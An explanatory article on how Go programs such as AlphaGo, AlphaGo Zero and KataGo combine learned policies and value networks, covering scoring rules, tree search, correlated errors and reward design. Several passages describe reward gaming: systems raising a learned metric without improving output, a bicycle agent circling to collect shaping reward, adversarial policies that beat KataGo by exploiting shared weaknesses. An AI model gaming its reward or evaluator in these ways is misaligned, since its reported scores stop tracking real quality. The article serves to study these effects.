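# Learned evaluators in Go-playing AI: how the policy and the evaluator train each other, and how evaluators are exploited

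## Go, self-play and the parts of a Go-playing program

Computer Go is the study of programs that play Go, a two-player board game from East Asia. Since 2016 the strongest of these programs have beaten the best human professionals. They contain a learned policy, which proposes moves, and a learned evaluator, which predicts from a position who will win. These can be separate neural networks (large adjustable functions fitted to examples) or two outputs of a single network, and both can learn from games the program plays against itself. The policy therefore helps determine which positions the evaluator learns from, and the evaluator influences which moves the policy comes to prefer. Go's scoring rules and the way programs look ahead strongly affect whether this training corrects its own mistakes and how an opponent can exploit those that remain.

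### The rules and the score

Black and White take turns placing stones of their own colour on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes it from the board. No move may recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board, so games can't repeat forever. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The player whose stones and surrounded territory cover more of the board wins.

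When people play Go, counting the score takes some judgement. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice, in which the players agree which stones are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture if play went on, and remove them before counting. If the players disagree, they play on or a referee decides. A program that plays millions of games against itself has no referee, so it needs rules that determine the score mechanically.

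John Tromp and Bill Taylor wrote such a set, the Tromp-Taylor rules, and list it in ten short lines in *The game of Go*. Under these rules, a player's score is the number of points her stones occupy plus the number of empty points that reach only her colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of adjacent empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. White usually gets a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second, and a fractional komi rules out ties. If Black scores 184 of the 361 points and White 177, a komi of 7.5 gives White the game by half a point.

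A computer can calculate this score for any arrangement of stones, including one where the fighting has not finished. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at the company DeepMind, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), chose Tromp-Taylor scoring to train the program AlphaGo Zero for this reason. They stopped any game that reached 722 moves, and human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled. They used Chinese rules for tournament games. Tromp-Taylor scoring counts any stone still on the board as alive, however hopeless its situation. If one stray white stone sits inside a large black area, the empty points connected to it reach both colours and count for neither player until Black plays the moves needed to capture it.

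### Proposing moves and judging positions

In principle a computer could solve Go outright. If both sides play perfectly from some position, the result is already fixed, and one can work it out backwards from the finished games. The value of a position to the player about to move is

v\*(s) = the largest value of −v\*(s′) over all legal moves,

where s′ is the position that the move leads to. The minus sign is there because s′ belongs to the opponent, and whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

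The calculation is too large to carry out. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, puts Go at about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. That makes roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible sequences of moves. The same estimate for chess, with 35 moves per position and 80 per game, is about 10^123. Many sequences pass through the same positions, but storing each position's value for reuse is also infeasible, because Go has about 10^172 positions.

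So a program has to cut the tree down. It can reduce the breadth by considering only plausible moves, and the depth by stopping early and estimating who is ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the pairing of a search function with an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same pairing with a handmade evaluation function. In Go, this approach had never produced a program near professional strength before AlphaGo, which learned both to pick plausible moves and to estimate who is ahead.

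A policy p(a|s) assigns a probability to each legal move a in position s. An evaluator is any learned model that scores positions or outputs. The policy is also called the task model, and the evaluator is also called the metric model. In a Go program, the evaluator is a value network. Its output v predicts the result for the player about to move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), with 0 meaning an even game. The player's chance of winning is (v + 1)/2. AlphaGo resigned when its best evaluation fell below −0.8, which is a 10% chance of winning.

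v predicts the outcome, written z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The rules determine z from the final position, whereas v is a network's estimate on the same scale and may be wrong. The reward is the signal that training maximizes, and in Go it is normally just the outcome. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes Go as having deterministic rules and one reward, at the end, so every earlier move earns zero.

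Self-play means training on games that a program plays against itself or its earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million such games in its first run, which lasted about three days.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search uses the policy and the evaluator to choose a move. It dates from 2006 and is named for the random playouts that early versions used to judge positions. The version described below is AlphaGo Zero's, which has no playouts.

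The search builds a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. Each branch stores four numbers: P, the probability that the policy gives the move; N, the number of times the search has gone down that branch; W, the sum of the evaluations found beneath it; and Q, their mean, W/N. One pass through the tree is called a simulation and has four steps.

The first is selection. Starting at the root, the program keeps following the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a) until it arrives at a position it has not yet added to the tree, called a leaf. U is a bonus for exploring:

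U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves at s) / (1 + N(s, a))

The constant c sets how much the program explores. A move gets a large bonus if the policy rates it highly and the search has rarely visited it. Each visit to the move increases the denominator and shrinks the bonus, while visits to the alternatives slowly raise the bonus again. The search is therefore guided largely by the policy at first and by Q after many visits.

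In the next step, expansion, the program adds the leaf to the tree and gives each legal move there its P from the policy, with N, W and Q set to zero. The value network then evaluates the leaf, unless the game has ended there, in which case the program uses the score under the rules. The original AlphaGo averaged the network's value with the result of one fast playout to the end of the game.

The last step is backup. The program goes back along the path to the root, adding one to N and the leaf's value to W on each branch, so that Q is always the mean of the leaf values found below that branch. The value changes sign at every level because the players alternate. Wang and colleagues write an equivalent search without the sign changes. They keep all values from the viewpoint of the player at the root, and take the maximum of Q + U on that player's turns and the minimum of Q − U on the opponent's.

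Suppose Black is to move and has two legal moves, A and B. (In real Go, one of them would be a pass, since passing is always legal.) The policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and c is 1. The network values in this example are invented.

| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Path | Leaf value for Black | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | A | −0.2 | A: N = 1, Q = −0.2 |
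| 2 | −0.2 + 0.30 = 0.10 | 0 + 0.40 = 0.40 | B | +0.3 | B: N = 1, Q = +0.3 |
| 3 | −0.2 + 0.42 = 0.22 | 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58 | B, then a White reply | +0.1 | B: N = 2, Q = +0.2 |

Before the first simulation the total number of visits is zero, so U is zero for both moves. In this example the program breaks the tie by choosing the move with the higher P, which is A. White is to move in the resulting position, and the network's output is +0.2 for White, or −0.2 for Black. In the second simulation U is 0.6 × √1 / 2 = 0.30 for A and 0.4 × √1 / 1 = 0.40 for B, so the program tries B and gets a higher value for Black.

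The third simulation chooses B again. The position after B is already in the tree, so the simulation continues through one of White's replies to a new leaf, where Black is to move and the value is +0.1. B's new Q is +0.2, the mean of this value and the +0.3 from the first visit to B.

If the search stopped here, the program would play B, which has two visits to A's one, although the policy on its own preferred A. The fourth simulation would also go to B, but if B's mean stayed at 0.2, both moves would then score 0.40, because A's bonus has kept growing. The search also depends on the choice of c. AlphaGo used c = 5 in its 2015 match against the European champion Fan Hui, and with that value the third simulation above would have gone to A.

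KataGo, an open-source program, uses a different starting value for untried moves. Starting a move at Q = 0 treats it as leading to an even game, which makes it look attractive whenever the player is losing. KataGo instead starts it at the average value of the position before the move, minus a penalty that grows with the total probability the policy assigns to the moves already explored.

When the simulations run out, the program in match play chooses the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest Q. A single outlying evaluation can give a move a high Q, and Silver and colleagues, in the AlphaGo paper, preferred the visit count because it is less sensitive to outliers. Visits are also the usual measure of search effort, so a program playing with 1,600 visits runs 1,600 simulations before each move. AlphaGo Zero did this in training, taking about 0.4 seconds a move.

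The benefit of all this searching shows up in Elo ratings, which give each player a number such that the gap between two players predicts their results. If A's rating is d points above B's, then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent wins about three games in four, and one rated 230 points above wins 79%. (Both DeepMind papers print the formula with e in place of 10, but the percentages they quote are correct only with 10.) In the AlphaGo Zero paper's tournament, the full program rated 5,185 with five seconds a move. The same network without search, playing the move with the highest policy probability, rated 3,055.

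Elo ratings have two limits that matter for a program trained on its own games. First, a rating only describes results against some pool of opponents. The AlphaGo Zero team included matches against human professionals in their calculation because self-play alone would have made the ratings unrealistically high. Second, Elo places all players on a single scale, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

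### The programs

AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, had separate policy and value networks. It learned first from human games and then from self-play, and its value network learned to predict who would win self-play games. One version, AlphaGo Fan, beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had defeated a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017.

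AlphaGo Zero, published later in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. It merged the policy and the evaluator into one network with two outputs. After three days of training it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, and a larger version trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2018, extended the method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

Outsiders can examine KataGo's code and trained networks, which David Wu released in 2019. DeepMind never made AlphaGo's public, as 김 (2026) notes in the Korean trade press article *신진서가 꺾은 바둑 AI '카타고'…알파고와 무엇이 다른가*. KataGo trains like AlphaZero, with some additions that let it learn with less computation, such as extra outputs that predict which player will end up owning each point.

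It also appears to be the strongest open program in late 2026. Wang and colleagues called it the strongest publicly available one in 2023, and in July 2026 the Korean daily Segye Ilbo called it the best-performing Go AI in existence (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). The latter is a newspaper's description, not a tournament result, but no other program has an obvious claim to be the strongest.

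The article was written after Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had just become the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. He went on to win the three-game series 2–1. KataGo gave him a two-stone handicap, which lets Black make two moves before White's first. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), that put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. Shin had five hours of thinking time, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

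## The value network, separate from the policy and then merged with it

AlphaGo Zero merged AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks into one. A policy and an evaluator that share most of their workings may also share their mistakes. A value network predicts who will win, which depends on who is playing, and this partly determines how serious the problem is.

### Value under a policy and value under perfect play

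Let a policy p choose the moves for both sides from a position s until the game ends. The value of s under p is the average outcome for the player about to move:

v^p(s) = E[z | s, both sides play p]

E is the average over all the games that could follow, weighted by their probability. The average is necessary because p picks moves at random according to its probabilities, so the same position can lead to a win in one game and a loss in another. The value under perfect play, v\*(s), involves no averaging, and with a fractional komi it is either +1 or −1 in every position.

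Suppose Black has exactly one winning move, and p plays it 70% of the time. If Black wins all of those games and loses all the others, v^p is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, while v\* is 1. The two values can even have opposite signs. Suppose instead that White has exactly one winning reply, but p plays it only 20% of the time and White loses otherwise. Then v^p is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for Black, while v\* is −1. A value network that outputs 0.6 here correctly predicts the average result of p's games, but it favors Black in a position that White wins with perfect play.

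In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues write that they would ideally like to know v\*, and that in practice they estimate v^p for their strongest policy. Their value network v_θ (θ stands for its adjustable weights) therefore rests on two approximations:

v_θ(s) ≈ v^p(s) ≈ v\*(s)

More training games improve the left-hand one. Only a better policy improves the right-hand one.

In a Go pattern called *ishinoshita*, a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures the opponent's stones in return. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (2025) covers one such problem, in which Black, moving first, can save a group. A learned value network rated one position in the problem at 0.99 for White, and a following one at −0.61 for Black. The paper suggests that the network misjudges such patterns because they are too rare in the training data. If so, more games of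 the same kind might not help much, because a policy that never plays the sacrifice produces games in which Black's group does die.

A value network can also be trained to approximate v\* directly. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained networks to predict the best value available one move ahead rather than the game's result. This target is the largest −V(s′) over the legal moves, with the rules supplying the value wherever the game ends. A blunder twenty moves later can change z but not this target. They tested the method on Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex, where solvers can compute v\* exactly, and their networks came closer to v\* than those of an AlphaZero-style program trained on the same number of examples. The drawback is that the target is itself a network's estimate, except near the end of a game.

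### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo in 2016

DeepMind began with a policy that imitated people. It took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on the KGS Go server and set one million aside for testing. It trained a 13-layer network on the rest, adjusting the weights to make the human's move more probable. In the test positions, the network's top choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. That figure comes from a large network whose outputs the team averaged over eight rotations and reflections of the board. The smaller, faster match version scored 55.4%.

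The team also trained a much cruder policy that looks only at small patterns of stones. It matched 24.2% of human moves but took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

Next came improvement by self-play. A copy of the imitating policy played games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game the program changed the weights according to

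change in weights ∝ z × (gradient of log p(a|s))

for every move a that the policy had made. The gradient is the direction that makes the move more probable, so a win makes all the winner's moves more likely and a loss makes all the loser's moves less likely. This is a blunt instrument. A brilliant move in a lost game counts against itself, and the error washes out only over many games. DeepMind ran about 1.28 million of them in a day, on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). Drawing opponents from a pool of old versions kept the policy from adapting too closely to its current self.

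The new policy won more than 80% of its games against the one that imitated people. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations a move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against it.

The last stage was the value network, which resembled the policy network but had a single number as its output. DeepMind fitted it by squared error, reducing the average of (z − v)² over a set of positions with known results. To see why this leads to v^p, fix one position and write m for its true v^p. Since z² is always 1, the average of (z − v)² works out to

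(1 − m²) + (m − v)²

The network can influence only the second term, which is smallest when v = m. In the 70% example above, m is 0.4, so even a perfect prediction has an average squared error of 0.84 on the −1 to +1 scale. A value network's error therefore never falls to zero on games whose results are still uncertain, and the useful comparison is often between its error on training positions and its error on new ones.

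By that comparison, the first attempt failed. Silver and colleagues trained the value network on complete human games, and its error was 0.19 on the training set but 0.37 on the test set. It was easier for the network to memorize how particular games ended than to learn what makes a position good, because consecutive positions differ by one stone and share a result. The 29.4 million positions from the KGS games therefore contain only 160,000 independent results.

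The cure was to use each game once. DeepMind generated over 30 million new games and took a single position from each, as follows:

1. Pick a random move number U between 1 and 450.
2. Play the first U − 1 moves with the human-imitating policy.
3. Play move U completely at random from the legal moves.
4. Play the rest of the game with the stronger self-play policy, and score it.
5. Keep only the position just after the random move, along with the result.

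The early part of the game and the random move add variety. They don't distort the target, because every move after the recorded position comes from the self-play policy, so the result is a fair sample of v^p for that policy. The error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on the test set. Training went through the data about 50 times, which left plenty of room for memorization, but memorizing apparently helped much less once no two positions came from the same game.

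DeepMind then ran the training pipeline a second time, using the value network in the self-play stage. It replaced z in the update with z − v(s), so that winning from an already winning position changed the policy very little. The value network, which had learned from the policy, now also helped train it, though Silver and colleagues describe the benefit as small.

### Rollouts and the mixed score

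Earlier Go programs evaluated positions with playouts, also called rollouts, in which a fast policy plays both sides to the end of the game. Averaging many rollouts gives an estimate of v^p for the fast policy. The rules determine each result, so the estimate has no network error, but the fast policy plays poor moves. The estimate is also noisy. In an even position, the average of 100 rollouts typically differs from the true v^p by about 0.1.

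Silver and colleagues compared the value network with rollouts on positions from expert human games. One pass through the value network predicted the winner consistently more accurately than 100 rollouts with the fast policy. It came close to the accuracy of 100 rollouts with the self-play policy, using 15,000 times less computation. That ratio is roughly as expected, since 100 games of around 150 moves each need 15,000 passes through a policy network.

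AlphaGo nevertheless kept the rollouts, and mixed v with the result z of one rollout at each leaf:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

With λ = 0.5, a leaf with v = 0.4 and a lost rollout scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. With a won rollout, it scores 0.7. Neither score means much by itself, but the search averages over many leaves. If the fast policy wins 55% of the rollouts in that part of the tree, the rollout result z averages 0.1, and the mixed score averages about 0.25.

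The AlphaGo paper gives Elo ratings for versions that scored leaf positions in different ways, each with five seconds per move. The right-hand column is for versions that used a simple pattern-based policy instead of the policy network.

| Leaf score | With the policy network | With a pattern-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts (λ = 0.5) | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Rollouts only (λ = 1) | 2,416 | 1,457 |
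| Value network only (λ = 0) | 2,177 | 1,655 |

With the policy network in use, the mixed version won 95% of its games against the rollouts-only version and 99% against the value-network-only version. Rollouts alone beat the value network alone in 61% of games, which is odd because the network was much better at predicting winners.

A plausible reason is that rollout errors average out better than the value network's errors. The luck in one rollout is unrelated to the luck in the next, so most of it cancels after a thousand visits. If the value network overrates a certain shape, it does so at nearly every leaf where the shape appears, and more visits don't correct the error. This can't be the whole explanation, because the order flips with the pattern-based policy (although the rollouts-only version in that column had no GPU work to do, so the hardware comparison isn't even). Silver and colleagues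 say the mixture succeeds because its parts are complementary. The value network approximates the results of strong play, while the rollouts give exact results of weak play.

### One policy for searching and another for judging

AlphaGo played better when its search was guided by the human-imitating policy than by the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy won more than four out of five games between the two. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas training to win concentrates on the single best move.

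This matters because the exploration bonus for a move is proportional to the probability P that the policy gives it. Suppose there are two moves, A and B, with c = 1, untried moves starting at Q = 0, and A's average value staying at 0.2. If the policy gives B a probability of 0.2, the search first tries B after 6 visits to A. If the policy gives B only 0.02, the search first tries it after 185. If B is the better move, the concentrated policy makes a short search visit mostly the worse one, and in a real tree the same thing can happen at every level.

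For judging positions, however, AlphaGo was stronger with a value network trained on the self-play policy's games than with one trained on the imitating policy's games. The evaluator should predict the result when both sides play well, because that result is closer to v\*, and variety for its own sake doesn't help with this.

So the program that beat Fan Hui took its move probabilities from one policy and its estimates of who was winning from a value network trained on the games of another, the self-play policy. The self-play policy contributed to the match only through this value network. AlphaGo Lee's value network was trained on games that the full program had played using search, so the player p in v^p was stronger than any policy network alone.

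### One network with two outputs

AlphaGo Zero merged the policy and value networks into one. In its smaller version, the board passes through a shared trunk of 39 layers, which performs nearly all the computation, and the network then splits into two short branches called heads. The policy head has two more layers and outputs 362 numbers, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value head has three more layers and outputs the single number v.

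The trunk was also of a newer type. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, which makes deep networks easier to train. To tell the effects of these changes apart, Silver and colleagues, in the AlphaGo Zero paper, built four networks:

| | Older convolutional layers | Residual layers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policy and value networks | "sep-conv", as in AlphaGo Lee | "sep-res" |
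| One network with two heads | "dual-conv" | "dual-res", as in AlphaGo Zero |

In the separate designs, the policy and the value each had a complete trunk of their own. All four designs were trained on the same 2 million self-play games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero, with the same objective (squared error for the value plus a penalty for mispredicting the moves that search preferred). The team then put each into AlphaGo Zero's search and had them play one another at five seconds a move.

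Residual layers added over 600 Elo, and combining the policy and value networks added around another 600. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners. Silver and colleagues attribute the gain from combining them partly to efficiency, since running one trunk takes about half as much computation as running two. They think it matters more that training one network for both purposes regularizes it, discouraging solutions that fit the training data without generalizing.

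Their experiment doesn't separate these reasons, because the combined network can run roughly twice as many simulations in five seconds, but other results allow a rough estimate of the effect of speed. Wang and colleagues reproduce ratings from earlier work in which AlphaZero gained 1,040 Elo when its search went from 800 to 16,000 simulations. That is about 4.3 doublings, or 240 Elo per doubling. The 2016 AlphaGo tests suggest a smaller effect. Averaging a policy network over two board orientations instead of one nearly doubled its running time, and its win rate against the standard version fell from 55% to 38%, a loss of about 120 Elo despite slightly better move prediction. By either estimate, speed accounts for less than half of the 600 Elo. The rest would have to come from better predictions, which fits what Silver and colleagues say.

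A more recent test had a different result. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained programs for 9 × 9 Go without tree search during training, and measured their progress by win rate against a fixed opponent. After 200 million simulated steps, the program with separate networks won 61% of its games and the one with a shared trunk won 53%. By 800 million steps, both won 89%. Sharing a trunk did not improve learning from the same amount of play, but it halved the computation needed. With equal computation, the shared network was ahead, by 80% to 61% early on and 89% to 85% later. A program without separate heads, in which policy and value had to share a single output, ended up winning 1% of its games.

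Part of the disagreement may be about data. Ota and colleagues' networks kept receiving new games, while the four AlphaGo Zero networks were all trained on the same 2 million. With a fixed set of games, a network can reduce its training error by memorizing results, as happened in 2016, but a trunk that must also predict moves has less freedom to do so. The AlphaGo Zero paper provides some support for this. When the team trained a two-headed network on the KGS games, with the value error given only a hundredth of its normal weight, that error was 0.177 in training and 0.185 on the test set. The gap between training and test error, which DeepMind had previously closed with 30 million extra games, had almost disappeared. The low weight is probably part of the reason, and Silver and colleagues mention it together with the shared architecture.

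I think the practical case for sharing a network is solid even if the regularizing effect turns out to be small, but a separate value network can still be useful. Boige and colleagues took MiniZero, an open AlphaZero-style program, and replaced its value estimates with those of their own network, which had learned from different games and a different target. With its policy and number of simulations unchanged, MiniZero then played better at both Othello and 9 × 9 Go. Running two networks takes longer, and Boige and colleagues present the hybrid as a diagnostic rather than a practical player.

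### Whether a separate evaluator is a better check

The policy and value heads might still make the same mistakes because they share a trunk. Suppose the trunk represents a group of stones badly. The policy head may give almost no probability to the move that kills the group, and the value head may score the position as if the group were safe. The search is then unlikely to try the killing move, and even if it does, the value head may still score the group as safe. If the networks were separate, one might avoid the other's mistake.

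How much of a chance depends on whether their errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models that each deliver a right-or-wrong verdict. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

joint error = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

If two networks are each wrong in 5% of positions and their errors are independent (r = 0), both are wrong together in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of positions. If the correlation between their errors is r = 0.5, that rate rises by 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95, to about 2.6%. In 10,000 positions, the policy makes 500 errors. An independent evaluator would repeat 25 of them, and the correlated one about 260. Most of the appeal of a second network is that it would repeat so few errors if it were independent, so it matters a lot whether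 independence is realistic.

The formula also shows that making the evaluator more independent isn't worthwhile if it loses too much accuracy. An evaluator that is wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of only 0.3, gives a joint error of 2.5%, which is hardly an improvement. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they had pairs of language models judge true and false statements. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method of reading their internal states, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly. Merging the networks in AlphaGo Zero made the value predictions more accurate, so it may have reduced joint errors even if it raised the correlation. Neither AlphaGo paper reports how often the policy and the evaluator were wrong together.

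Separate networks trained on the same games would probably not be close to independent, because they see the same positions and neither sees the kinds of position that the games lack. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, measured something similar with image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks on the same images, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the examples, and found that the two networks disagreed about as often as either one was wrong.

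When the verdict is yes or no, two networks disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If each has error rate e and they are wrong together at rate j, they disagree at rate 2(e − j). By that result, this rate equals e, so j = e/2 and half of each network's errors are shared. At a 5% error rate, the correlation between their errors is 0.47, close to the 0.5 in the example above.

Training the networks on separate data helped surprisingly little. By the same arithmetic, Jiang and colleagues' pairs shared roughly 50–62% of their errors when trained on the same images, and roughly 44–50% when trained on non-overlapping halves of the data. Their classifiers chose among 10 or 100 categories and could be wrong in different ways, so these percentages are only approximate for a network choosing between two answers. A policy and a value network have different tasks, which might make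 them less alike than two copies of one classifier. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure of 0.5, but a value near zero looks very unlikely.

Go programs show the same tendency. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent only to beat KataGo, then ran it without further training against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which other teams had built and trained on their own games. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an opponent that could exploit only KataGo's particular weaknesses should win almost no games against programs this strong. A human player then used the same strategy to beat several programs, so the weakness persisted despite their different weights and training games.

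Language models look even less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors. These tasks differ from judging a Go position, and errors in a numerical forecast don't fit directly into the formula above, but the results give no reason to expect separately built models to make independent errors.

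Sharing a trunk doesn't force the two outputs to be wrong together. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program with one trunk and two heads. They collected puzzles where the correct move was the top choice partway through the network but not in its final policy output. In 97.0% of these, the value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's final choice, so a search using this value head would have a good chance of correcting the policy. The figure is probably too high, because the team kept only puzzles where the policy got all the later moves right once the first had been played, and because the value head evaluated positions one move further on. But it does show that the value head can be right when the policy head is wrong, even though they share a trunk.

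Separate information seems to matter more than separate weights. AlphaGo's rollouts were a crude evaluator, yet adding them to the value network raised AlphaGo's rating by over 700 Elo, and every rollout ended in a score that came from the rules, independently of the network. AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts when it merged the networks. After that, scores from the rules could correct its evaluations only when the search reached the end of a game or when the network trained on the results of finished games.

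## Whether an evaluator is a reward

In AlphaGo and its successors, the reward is the outcome of the game. The value network forecasts that outcome, and when the forecast differs from the result, training changes the forecast. The network's output is easy to mistake for the reward in AlphaGo Zero because nearly every score that guides the program's search comes from that network.

### Reward, value function, reward model and metric

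People often run four kinds of score together, because each attaches a number to a position, a game or an answer.

| Score | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Training makes it as large as possible | The outcome z of a Go game |
| Value function | It forecasts the reward | AlphaGo Zero's v |
| Reward model | Training uses this learned score as the reward | A network fitted to people's ratings of a chatbot's answers |
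| Evaluation metric | People use it to report performance | An Elo rating |

The rows differ in how the evaluator is used, so the same network can move from one row to another. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) gives the example of BLEURT, a learned metric for generated text that researchers introduced in 2020 and tried as a reward model a year later. Once a system is trained to raise a metric's score, a high score is weaker evidence of quality, because the system may have learned to raise the score without improving its output.

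Matches between programs measure strength, but they can also influence training. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program that learns from its own games and plays separate matches against the engine Stockfish. Those matches serve only as a metric, because their results never enter the training data. AlphaGo Zero's test matches did affect training. Silver and colleagues let a new network generate self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network. They did not adjust any network's weights to win these matches, but the results determined which network produced the next training games.

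AlphaGo Zero's training minimizes

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

where π(a) comes from the search's visit counts and the sum runs over all moves. Suppose v is 0.8 and the player goes on to lose. Then z is −1, the squared error is 3.24, and training lowers v for positions like this one. With a reward model it would be the other way round. The score of 0.8 would stand, and training would make the policy produce more outputs like the one that earned it.

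### What the search acts on

Calling the evaluator a reward is loose but has some justification. During a search, the program in effect plays a shortened game that usually ends at the leaf and is scored by the network's estimate v instead of the final result z. If an error in the network raises a leaf's value from 0.2 to 0.6, the search responds exactly as it would to a real improvement.

The policy's part of AlphaGo Zero's loss also leaves out the game's outcome. The policy head learns to match the search's visit counts, which depend on the evaluator's output v, so the outcome affects the policy mostly through the evaluator. In the 2016 AlphaGo, by contrast, the self-play policy learned directly from wins and losses.

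So v functions as a reward while the program chooses a move. Over training as a whole, it is still a forecast, because a program that reaches highly rated positions and then loses is not rewarded for reaching them.

### Paying the program for good positions

A small example shows what would change if the evaluator became the reward. The opponent plays a fixed policy, so its replies are part of the program's environment. The program starts in a position with V = 0.6. It can win in two moves, passing through a position with V = 0.9, or it can pass through ten positions, all with V = 0.9, and then lose. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.

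| Payment after each move | Win quickly | Hover, then lose |
|---|---|---|
| V(s′), the value of the new position | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 | 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8.0 |
| V(s′) − V(s), the change in value | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0 − 1.9 = −1.6 |

Under the first scheme, a player gets four times as much reward for losing slowly as for winning. Go's ban on repeated positions would stop a player from prolonging a game forever, but AlphaGo Zero's training games could last 722 moves, so a player could still delay the end for a long time.

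Under the second scheme, the intermediate values cancel:

[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [z − V(s_last)] = z − V(s₀)

Since V(s₀) is the same whatever the program does, the policy with the highest average total also has the highest average z, even if V is badly wrong. An inaccurate V might still slow learning down.

It matters that the last reward uses z, the game's actual result. If the network rated the finished position too, the evaluator would be the reward, because the total would be V(s_final) − V(s₀) and the best policy would end games in positions the network overrates.

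Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. One can add to any reward a payment of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing the best policy. Φ is any function of the position, called a potential, and γ is the factor by which the problem discounts later rewards (1 in Go). The example above is the case where Φ is V, with Φ set to zero once the game is over. Other kinds of added payment can change the best policy. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a program learning to ride a bicycle that went round in circles to collect its extra reward. With γ = 1, a potential-based payment would have added up to zero on every lap.

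DeepMind used the same cancellation in 2016, when it trained AlphaGo's policy a second time with z − v(s) in place of z. This difference is the sum of all the changes in value from position s to the end of the game, so the value network could help train the policy without becoming its reward. But the theorem covers only the best possible policy, and we can infer little from it about what a partly trained program will have learned.

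### When the evaluator ends the game

Resignation complicates the claim that the outcome comes from the rules. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned a self-play game when both its search value for the current position and the value of its best move fell below a threshold. It then recorded the game as a loss and trained on that result. If the value network underrated some kind of position, the program could resign there and produce data that confirmed the mistake.

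Silver and colleagues limited the damage by switching off resignation in 10% of self-play games. They used these games to measure how often the program won when it would otherwise have resigned, and the training system automatically set the resignation threshold to keep such false resignations below 5%.

If this means 5% of resignations, the true average outcome at the point of resignation is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. Nine games in ten are recorded as −1 and one in ten is recorded with its real result, so the recorded average is −0.99. An error of 0.09 in positions that are nearly lost is probably harmless.

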